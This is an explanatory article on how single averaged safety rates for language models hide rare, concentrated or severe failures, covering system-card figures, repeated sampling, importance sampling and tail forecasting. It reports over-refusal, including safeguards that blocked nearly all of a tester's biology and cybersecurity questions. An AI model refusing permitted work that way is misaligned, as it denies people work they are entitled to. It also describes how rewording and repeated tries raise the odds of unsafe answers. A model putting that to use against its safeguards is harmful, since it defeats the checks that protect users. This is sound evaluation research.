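# Why single summary rates in safety evaluations can hide harms in the tails

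## What a safety rate averages over

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests how often the model does something that its developer, a customer or a regulator wants it not to do, such as explaining how to build a weapon or helping with a fraud. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results in a document called a system card. Most of the results are single percentages, each of which is an average. A model that fails now and then on every kind of request can have the same average as a model that fails every time on a few kinds. Mild failures also count as much as serious ones. The tail of a distribution is its worst small share of cases, whether those are prompts, responses or users, and harm in the tail may barely move the average.

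### How an evaluation produces a number

Contreras (2026) followed the usual steps on a small scale in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*. Contreras wrote ten safety policies, on subjects such as self-harm, malicious use and misinformation. A program turned each policy into 25 prompts meant to get a model to break it, and 20 commercial language models answered all 250. Another language model, acting as the judge, marked each answer as a pass or a fail. Each model's safety score was the share of its answers that passed.

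The best model scored 86.2% and the worst 52.4%. Averaging the same answers by policy gives a wider range, from 95.7% on misinformation to 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. So the mix of policies matters at least as much as the choice of model. Testing the same models with more privacy prompts would have lowered the average score.

Many judges, human or automated, first give each response a harm score, a number where higher means worse. The evaluator then picks a threshold and counts every response at or above it as unsafe. The failure rate is the share of unsafe responses, and the pass rate is one minus the failure rate. Contreras's judge assigned pass or fail directly, so the threshold was implicit in how it read the policy. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three language models grade the severity of bias, unfairness and other harms in each answer, and kept the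 grades.

The refusal rate, a separate measure, is the share of requests that a model declines, and over-refusal is declining a harmless one. A refusal usually counts as a pass on a harmful prompt, but an answer that includes a refusal can still fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's grading flagged many answers of this type as harmful.

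Developers report over-refusal next to the pass rate because a model that refused everything would pass every harmful prompt and be useless. Improving one measure can worsen the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more.

### What current system cards publish

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, covers one model under two sets of safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors in November. The card reports two headline rates for single prompts. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts on which the model did not help with the requested harm, and the over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts it declined. Anthropic pools both rates over 16 policy areas and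 seven languages. It measures them twice, once through the programming interface (API) with no standing instructions and once on the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
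| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

With the same weights, Fable 5.1 fails on 5.33% of harmful prompts in one setting and 0.47% in the other, a roughly elevenfold difference.

The pooled pass rates of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API differ by 1.67 percentage points, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to a single policy area, illegal substances. If the 16 areas carry equal weight (the card's pooled table does not give the weights), the pass rates in that area must differ by at least 13 points to account for more than half of the gap. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would have no reason to suspect a difference that large. The difference could also seem more serious than it is, because Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly and many of the flagged answers actively discouraged drug use.

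The card is more detailed for longer conversations, with a separate rate for each topic, though Anthropic warns against comparing topics because each has its own grading rubric. The separate tables for child safety show how much the type of test matters. On the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of single harmful prompts about child safety but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% (±6 points) of the conversations. On claude.ai, the conversation rate was 100%.

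Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate on single prompts than Opus 5 had, again mainly because of prompts about illegal substances. In conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. These changes would partly cancel out in a single pooled rate.

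OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results in separate sections for challenging prompts, users under 18, tasks in which the model acts as an agent, images, and jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has much the same structure. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and makes fewer needless refusals.

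OpenAI found that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain, but the single rate doesn't show how the other 8.5% is distributed. Every jailbreak might work about one time in twelve, or about one jailbreak in twelve might work every time and the rest never. The difference matters to a defender because a filter can block a few reliable jailbreaks but can do much less when every jailbreak has a small chance of working.

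### The rate as a set of nested averages

Suppose a user *u* sends a prompt *x*, the model samples an answer *y*, and a judge gives the answer a harm score *s*(*x*, *y*). Write *t* for the threshold. The indicator **1**{*s* ≥ *t*} equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The failure rate *R* is then

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\mid u}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x,y)\ge t\}\,\big]\Big]$$

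where each E is an average over whatever its subscript names: answers given the prompt, then prompts given the user, then users. The formula loses information in four places, and it is easiest to find them by reading from the inside out.

A binary harm indicator discards severity. In Anthropic's conversation test for influence operations, partial help towards a harmful goal counts as harmful even when the model stops short of the full request, so partial help and a finished propaganda campaign both enter the average as 1.

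The innermost average is over repeated answers to the same prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce a safe answer on one try and an unsafe answer on the next. The per-prompt failure probability, *p*(*x*), is the chance that one sampled answer to prompt *x* is unsafe. An evaluator who samples only one answer per prompt can't observe *p*(*x*), only a 1 if that answer is unsafe or a 0 if it is safe.

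The middle average combines results from different prompts. The influence-operations test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, 160 in all. If a model scored 90%, its 16 failures could include one conversation from every scenario, or all ten from one scenario and six from another.

At the broadest level, a safety rate averages over users. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards, which pass certain queries to a less capable model, stepped in during less than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of the model, the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be right. If 4% of sessions belong to people in those two fields, and the safeguards step in every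 time for them and never for anyone else, the average is 4%. The average was therefore a poor guide to what a working biologist would experience. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic later cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

Many tests use a fixed list of *n* prompts instead of real users. The evaluator collects *k* answers to each prompt, often just one, and averages the *n* × *k* results. Each prompt then has the weight the evaluator gave it, which may be far from how often people send similar prompts.

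### Two pairs of models with the same average

For example, two models take a test with 1,000 prompts. Model A has a 2% chance of failing on each prompt, independently of the others. Model B always fails on 20 of the prompts and never fails on the other 980. Both have a failure rate of 2%.

With one answer per prompt, the evaluator sees roughly 20 failures from either model. Model A's count varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, while B's is always 20, but the evaluator can't see this difference in a single run. If A fails on 17 prompts in one run, the results look the same as those of a model that always fails on those 17 prompts. To tell the two patterns apart, the evaluator has to send the same prompts again.

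The reason is that a yes-or-no outcome has only one free number. If it is 1 with probability *R*, it is 0 with probability 1 − *R*, and its variance has to be *R*(1 − *R*). Knowing the rate, one knows everything there is to know about a single such outcome. For a prompt drawn at random from the list, the variance splits into two parts:

$$R(1-R) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(x)(1-p(x))\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big[p(x)\big]$$

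The first part is the randomness of answers to the same prompt, and the second is the spread between prompts. In Example 1 the total variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for both models. It is all in the first part for A, because every *p*(*x*) is 0.02, and all in the second for B, because every *p*(*x*) is either 0 or 1. With only one answer per prompt, we can estimate the total but not how it splits between the two parts. Anything a failure rate hides must therefore be a difference between prompts or users, or a difference in severity that the threshold discarded.

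In Example 2, which is about severity, Model A has a harm score of 0 on 90% of cases and 1 on the other 10%. Model B has a harm score of 0 on 97.5% of cases and 4 on the other 2.5%. Both models have a mean harm score of 0.1.

The distribution function gives, for each value *t*, the share of cases with a score of *t* or less. For model A, it is 0.90 from a score of 0 up to 1, where it jumps to 1, and for model B, it is 0.975 from a score of 0 up to 4. Conversely, a quantile gives the score below which a stated share of cases falls, so the 0.95 quantile separates the worst 5% from the rest. When scores come in steps, as they do here, the quantile is by convention the lowest score at which the distribution function reaches the stated share.

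| Example 2 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm score | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Failure rate, threshold at 1 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Failure rate, threshold at 2 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 0.95 quantile | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 quantile | 1 | 4 |

Models A and B have the same mean harm. With the threshold at 1, model B looks four times as safe as model A, but with the threshold at 2, model A looks perfectly safe. The quantiles also disagree, because B's 0.95 quantile falls among its harmless cases and its 0.99 quantile among its severe ones. All of these figures are correct, but each describes only one feature of the distribution function. An evaluator who publishes only one of them has decided, perhaps unintentionally, which feature counts.

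### When the mean is enough

The mean is the right summary when harms add up, are equally severe and matter the same whoever they affect. For example, a shop's website assistant might sometimes give the wrong opening hours. Each mistake costs the shop about the same, and it makes little difference which customer gets it. The expected total cost is the number of requests times the failure rate times the cost of one mistake, however the mistakes cluster. Likewise, in Example 1, a million requests spread evenly over the 1,000 prompts produce about 20,000 failures from either model. Knowing which prompts fail would help an engineer repair model B, but it would not change the total.

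A mean of graded harm scores can serve the same purpose when harms differ in severity, provided the scores are proportional to severity. In Example 2, the two models are equally harmful only if a score of 4 is four times as bad as a score of 1. Judges' scales are rarely known to meet this condition. Abhishek and colleagues treat their own scores as a ranking only, not calibrated to real-world harm. The same caution applies to averages over the tail.

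The mean is also easier to estimate than a tail measure, since every case contributes to it, whereas only ten cases in a test of 1,000 lie beyond the 0.99 quantile. In practice, it may rank models much as a tail measure would. Abhishek and colleagues, who argue against relying on means, compared eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. They used both the mean score and the average over the worst 5%, a measure called conditional value at risk. They cite Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose means are nearly equal (0.46 and 0.45) but whose worst 5% average 3.50 and 3.78, a difference of 8%. They also note that some models close together in the ranking are statistically indistinguishable. These two models are the only pair of the eleven whose order changes between the two measures.

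The three conditions fail most clearly for the requests that safety evaluators worry about most. Failures may be concentrated among particular people. For example, a 1% failure rate pooled evenly over seven languages could be 7% in one language and zero in the other six. A working recipe for a toxin is also far more harmful than a rude joke. The harms don't add up either, since an attacker who has one complete recipe gains little from a fifth. In Example 1, an attacker who wants that recipe must find one of the 20 prompts on which model B always fails, but can repeat any prompt to model A until it fails.

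## Failures concentrated in a few prompts

Model A in Example 1, which fails occasionally on every prompt, and model B, which always fails on the same 20, are the two extremes of how concentrated failures can be. A third model, C, could fail 10% of the time on 200 of the 1,000 prompts and never on the other 800, and it would also have a 2% failure rate. The three models differ in how many prompts produce at least one failure after several tries at each.

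### At least one failure in *k* tries

Suppose a user sends the same prompt *k* times, each time in a new conversation, so that the answers are independent. If the per-prompt failure probability is *p*, one answer is safe with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* are safe with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one unsafe answer is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For model A and 50 tries, this is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> = 0.636, so A fails at least once on about 636 of the 1,000 prompts. Model B fails only on the same 20 prompts as on the first try.

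| Tries per prompt | Prompts failed, model A | Prompts failed, model C | Prompts failed, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 96 | 82 | 20 |
| 50 | 636 | 199 | 20 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |

After 50 tries per prompt, each model has given about 1,000 unsafe answers out of 50,000, so the failure rate is still 2% for all three.

For a given failure rate *R*, the expected share of prompts that have failed after *k* tries lies between *R*, as for model B, and 1 − (1 − *R*)<sup>*k*</sup>, as for model A. This is because (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is convex in *p*, so spreading the probabilities out around the same average can't lower the expected share of prompts that haven't failed yet. With a rate of 2% and 50 tries, the expected share that has failed could be anywhere from 2% to 64%.

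If a user sends one prompt from the list once, and we don't know which, the chance of an unsafe answer is 2% for each of these models, so the failure rate is the right number for that user. For someone who keeps sending the same prompt, the risk depends on *p* for that prompt and the number of tries. With model A, the chance of at least one unsafe answer to any given prompt is 64% within 50 tries and 95% within 149. With model B, repeating a prompt doesn't raise the chance. Software that automatically retries requests also draws several answers to the same prompt, so repeated tries don't always come from an attacker.

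In real models, *p* varies across prompts and is sometimes very close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how this variation affects the pooled results, using data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that the model had resisted every attempt so far shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over all prompts shrank much more slowly for most of the models, roughly as a power of *k*.

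The slow decline comes from the prompts with tiny failure probabilities. Suppose *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is then 1/(*k* + 1), so about 2% of prompts still haven't failed after 50 tries. If *p* were 0.5 for every prompt, practically none would be left. Llama 3 8B was the exception in the jailbreak data. It was jailbroken on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, and the pooled success curve for attackers rose faster than any power law. The shape of the curve over repeated tries therefore gives information about the spread of *p* that the first-try rate does not.

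### What thousands of answers to the same request reveal

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each. Larsen varied only the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs.

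The unstable prompts were concentrated in particular subjects. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer differed from the majority label on about 7.5% of prompts. This is an error rate for individual prompts, and such errors can partly cancel in an average. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, found a similar pattern in two older OpenAI models. Both refused more than 94% of the time overall, but one complied at least once on 28% of the prompts and the other on 32%.

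Twenty answers are too few to reliably find a failure that happens once in a thousand tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers per request from each of five open models, more than 15 million answers in all. The 313 harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and none contained a jailbreak. An automated judge scored each answer's harm from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. They also collected one answer per request at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word.

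| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rises from 5 requests to about 232, and for Olmo-3-7B it rises from 1 to 56. The change in temperature may explain a small part of the increase, since the 10,000 answers were drawn at temperature 1. But Angell and colleagues found that the share kept rising as they drew more answers at that temperature.

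The last column shows how widely failures are spread across requests, not how often they occur. A request counts the same whether it produced one harmful answer or 9,000. The column is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, those errors alone would put about 63% of requests in the column.

The ranking of two models also changed with the number of tries. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more requests after 1,000 tries each. A small change to Example 1 produces the same kind of reversal. If model B always failed on 30 prompts instead of 20, it would look worse than model A after one try, with 30 failed prompts against about 20, but far better after 50 tries, with 30 against 636. Which model is safer may therefore depend on how often people will repeat a request.

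### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes too much computation for routine testing, and even that is too few to measure probabilities well below 1 in 10,000. With 500 ordinary answers and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator has a 5% chance of seeing any failure. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They drew answers from an auxiliary model that produces harmful answers more often, then corrected for the difference between the two models.

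Write *m*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model under test gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *q*(*y* | *x*) for the same probability under the auxiliary model. Let *h*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. With *k* answers drawn from the auxiliary model, the estimate is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{m(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(x,y_i)$$

An answer's weight is the ratio *m*/*q*. If the auxiliary model is a thousand times as likely as the tested model to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

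The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true failure probability. Averaging over the auxiliary model's answers multiplies each weight by *q*, which cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{m}{q}\,h\right]=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{m(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,h(x,y)=\sum_y m(y\mid x)\,h(x,y)=p(x)$$

This works only if the auxiliary model could produce every harmful answer that the tested model could. Otherwise some failures would be missing from the sum.

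An unbiased estimate is useful only if its variance is small. With ordinary sampling, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. With importance sampling, it is

$$\frac{p\,\bar w-p^2}{k}$$

where *w̄* is the average weight of the harmful answers that the tested model gives. Ordinary sampling is the case where every weight is 1. The variance falls if the average weight is below 1, as it is when the auxiliary model makes those answers more likely. In the ideal case, every harmful answer has a weight of exactly *p*, and the variance is zero.

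For example, suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the auxiliary model once in ten, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from the auxiliary model. Among 500 answers from the auxiliary model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.001 to correct for the higher likelihood, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 13% of the estimate. An evaluator would need about 555,000 answers from the tested model to get the same precision.

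The actual saving was smaller, with Angell and colleagues matching the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. No auxiliary model raises the probability of all harmful answers equally, so the weights vary, and a few answers with large weights can dominate the sum. A more harmful auxiliary model produces more failures to count, but its answers tend to be less like the tested model's and to have more uneven weights. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts in answers to ordinary questions, and it saved most where the behaviour was rarest.

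For most requests, estimates from 1,000 answers agreed well with those from 10,000 answers sampled in the ordinary way, but this check is weak for the rarest failures. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the failure probability runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. One published estimate, 5 in a trillion, is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers could not use it on a closed model, though its developer could. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and only models that answer without a separate reasoning step. They used their estimates to forecast the risk from prompts outside the test.

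### The effect of harmless rewording

An estimate of *p* applies to only one wording of a request, however exact it is. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to get around safety training. The estimated failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

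The worst of 25 estimates could be partly due to chance, so the researchers also drew ordinary answers to the rewordings that looked worst. They used 100 requests and drew 100 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These increases measure the range between wordings, since each original is compared with the worst of 25 versions. A typical rewording may have a much smaller effect.

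People phrase the same request in different ways. The chance of a failure for a user who asks once is therefore an average over wordings, and a test with one wording per request may estimate it poorly. A persistent user who rephrases the request may happen on a wording that fails much more often, and a test that only repeats the original would miss it.

### How concentrated the failures are

Many requests get at least one harmful answer in 10,000, but most of them may contribute very little to the failure rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran the same 313 StrongREJECT requests 25 times each on Qwen 2.5 7B, with a basic safety prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests. Only 46 of the 7,825 answers (0.6%) were unsafe, and all 46 came from six prompts, which failed about 31% of the time.

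If every prompt had the same 0.6% chance of failing on each try, the formula for repeated tries predicts that about 43 prompts would fail at least once in 25 tries. The real pattern is much closer to model B than to model A. Six particular prompts get an unsafe answer almost one time in three, but a developer who looked only at the 0.6% might think that every prompt carries a small random risk.

Without the safety prompt, 485 answers (6.2%) were unsafe. They came from 57 prompts, which failed 34% of the time on average. The safety prompt cut the failure rate by a factor of ten, mainly by reducing the number of prompts that failed. The prompts that still failed did so almost as often as before. The exact counts depend on the judge. With a second automated grading method, there were 102 unsafe answers from 16 prompts with the safety prompt in place.

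These findings are compatible with the 63.9% that Angell and colleagues found for the same model, although they used a different judge and a higher temperature. A model can fail often on a few prompts and only once in several thousand tries on a great many others. The prompts that fail often produce most of the unsafe answers, but the rare failures matter when people repeat requests thousands of times or when millions of people use the model.

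Broadwater and Broadwater also ran a larger test on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on risk categories from government regulations and company policies. They collected five answers per prompt, then 150 new ones in a separate run. They called a prompt a hidden failure if all five of the first answers passed but at least one answer in the second run failed.

| AIR-Bench result | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
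|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 answers per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 answers per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 answers | 1,554 | 290 |
| Hidden failures | 790 | 214 |

Sampling thirty times as many answers barely changed the failure rate, but it doubled the number of failing prompts found for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma. Five answers per prompt were enough to measure the average over thousands of prompts but not to show which prompts were safe, since a prompt that fails 10% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing all five tries. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly cautioned in the alignment section of its GPT-6 Astra card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

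An earlier paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), compared four models on about 225 AIR-Bench prompts. Models that scored similarly on a test with three answers per prompt differed by up to a factor of two in failure probability when Broadwater drew 20 to 100 answers. Broadwater concluded that tests with few answers systematically underestimate risk. Such tests do undercount the prompts that can fail, but the expected failure rate is the same for any number of answers if the temperature and scoring stay the same. The two tests also used different scoring rules, which may explain part of the gap between models.

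### Choosing which prompts to test again

Qwen had passed 4,923 prompts, and repeating each one 150 times takes about 740,000 answers. Broadwater and Broadwater tried to get most of the benefit from a small fraction of those answers by predicting which prompts were most likely to fail later.

The researchers described each prompt by 1,024 numbers from an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers, and by 35 simple features such as length and readability. They then trained a model made of many small decision trees on the first five answers to predict which kinds of prompts tended to fail. To keep the test fair, they scored each prompt with a version of the model trained without that prompt or any other with the same intent. They ranked the prompts that had no failures in those five answers by this score and checked the results of the 150-answer run for the top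 10%.

For Qwen, the top 10% of the ranking was 493 prompts, which contained 201 hidden failures, or 25.4% of the total. A random sample of the same size would contain about 10%. For Gemma, the top 10% contained 40 hidden failures, or 18.7% of the total. The top 10% therefore contained about 2.5 times as many hidden failures as expected by chance for Qwen and 1.9 times as many for Gemma.

Much of this gain doesn't require a trained model. Ranking prompts by their similarity to the nearest known failures found 190 of Qwen's hidden failures, almost as many as the full method. Failing prompts evidently tend to resemble one another, so a single failure is a good reason to test similar requests more heavily. Length was a less reliable guide, since testing the longest prompts first did better than chance for Gemma but worse than chance for Qwen.

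The ranking can guide limited testing, but a low score is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and more than four fifths of Gemma's were outside the top 10%. The failure rate among the selected prompts would also overstate the rate for the whole test, because the method picks prompts with a high predicted risk of failure. Broadwater and Broadwater tested the ranking on held-out groups of prompts from the same benchmark, so it may do worse on requests from real users. The ranking caught one of the two hidden failures on StrongREJECT with the safety prompt, but two failures are too few to judge it by.

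## Estimating the worst prompts at deployment scale from a small test

Repeating the prompts in a test can't reveal failures on prompts outside it. A test may have a thousand prompts, while a popular service answers billions. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model fail every time. A test of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the service's traffic has a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt, but a billion deployment prompts would include about 1,000 of them. If *m* test prompts and *n* deployment prompts come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the riskiest, so the chance that the riskiest one is in the test is *m*/(*m* + *n*). For a test of a thousand and a deployment of a billion, that is about one in a million.

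*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this unseen risk using each prompt's failure probability, *p*, which shows how close the prompt is to failing even when all its answers so far have been safe. The paper measures how quickly the highest values of *p* rise as the number of prompts grows, then extends the trend to the size of a deployment.

### Three measures of deployment risk

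Write *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*n*</sub> for the failure probabilities of the *n* prompts in a deployment. The worst-prompt risk is the highest of these. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose *p* exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

These measures can differ greatly. If a million prompts each have a *p* of one in a million, the worst-prompt risk is one in a million and no prompt has a *p* above 50%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one prompt has a *p* of 63% and the rest have a *p* of zero, the aggregate risk is the same, but the worst-prompt risk is 63%.

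Jones and colleagues calculate all three from *Q*(*n*), the failure probability that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. *Q*(*n*) is their forecast of the worst-prompt risk. The behaviour frequency above a level *τ* is 1/*n*′, where *Q*(*n*′) = *τ*. For the aggregate risk, they simulate deployments, taking failure probabilities from the test for common prompts and from the forecast for rarer ones.

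### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

A small test contains no one-in-a-million prompt, so the researchers have to extrapolate *Q*(*n*):

1. Estimate *p* for each of the *m* test prompts, for example by sampling many answers to each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score is −2.22 when *p* is 1 in 10,000, 0.37 when it is 50% and 2.25 when it is 90%.
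3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the survival probability *S*, the share of all prompts that score higher. A standard estimate for the *i*-th highest score is *i*/(*m* + 1). Fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, by least squares.
4. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, read off the score and convert it back to a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

The score has no upper limit, so every point on the fitted line converts back to a valid probability, whereas a line fitted to *p* itself would eventually pass 1. On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log *p* by the same factor.

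For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the highest *p* is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in 100 million, and the top ten scores lie on a straight line. The highest *p* has half the −log *p* of the tenth highest, so extending the line halves the smallest −log *p* again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Prompts at least this risky | Score | Failure probability *p* | Source |
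|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | −0.14 | 32% | Forecast |

This test would almost certainly show no failures with one answer per prompt. Yet for a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the forecast worst-prompt risk is 10%, and one prompt in 10,000 has a *p* above 1%. Averaging *p* along the line gives about 5.7 failures per million prompts, so the aggregate risk is about 43%.

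Real scores scatter around the line, and with only ten points, a single prompt can change the forecast substantially. If the highest *p* in the test were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 10% to 32%.

### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory describes the highest of many random values, much as the central limit theorem describes their average. The theory's main result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of many independent draws, shifted and rescaled as the number of draws grows. If the distribution of this maximum settles into a stable shape, that shape must be one of three types. The first arises from heavy tails, which shrink slowly, like a power of the value. The second arises from values with a hard upper limit. The third, called the Gumbel distribution, arises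 from many lighter tails, including those of the exponential and normal distributions.

For a Gumbel distribution with location *μ* and scale *β*, the survival probability at a high score is

$$S(\psi)=1-\exp\!\big(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\big)\approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives log *S* ≈ −(*ψ* − *μ*)/*β*, which is a straight line.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three kinds applies to a given model, or how far into the tail the line becomes a good approximation. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training. As developers use more computation, the logarithm of a model's average prediction loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation. Searching through more prompts for the one most likely to produce a certain text is also a kind of optimisation, so it may follow a similar pattern. This analogy is a reason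 to try the line, but not proof that it will hold. For example, a normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel group, but its log survival curve keeps bending downwards, so a long straight-line extrapolation would be too high.

An evaluator could try to estimate the shape of the tail instead of assuming it, but would need far more than ten points. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the toxicity of answers from four open models and estimated the tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavy one and negative for one with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. The pilot data passed a standard test of fit, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take at least 1,570 tail scores per model,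 or about 31,000 prompts if the tail is the worst 5%. After a rescaling that removed the upper limit on toxicity scores, the tails looked light, as the Gumbel case requires. This supports the line only indirectly, because Zhou scored single answers and did not measure each prompt's probability of failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, which were about misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts seeking dangerous information on each of 19 topics in chemistry and biology. They divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast for each deployment set with its actual worst prompt. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models. To avoid sampling billions of answers, they defined *p* as the probability of one fixed harmful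 sentence, which they could compute directly from the model's word probabilities.

They compared the line with a log-normal fit, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary prompts influence its forecast of the tail much more than they influence the line's. For worst-prompt risk in the misuse experiments, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude for the line and 2.4 for the log-normal fit, or factors of about 50 and 250. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the log-normal fit 72%. The average error counts overestimates and underestimates equally, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes a false alarm or wastes testing effort.

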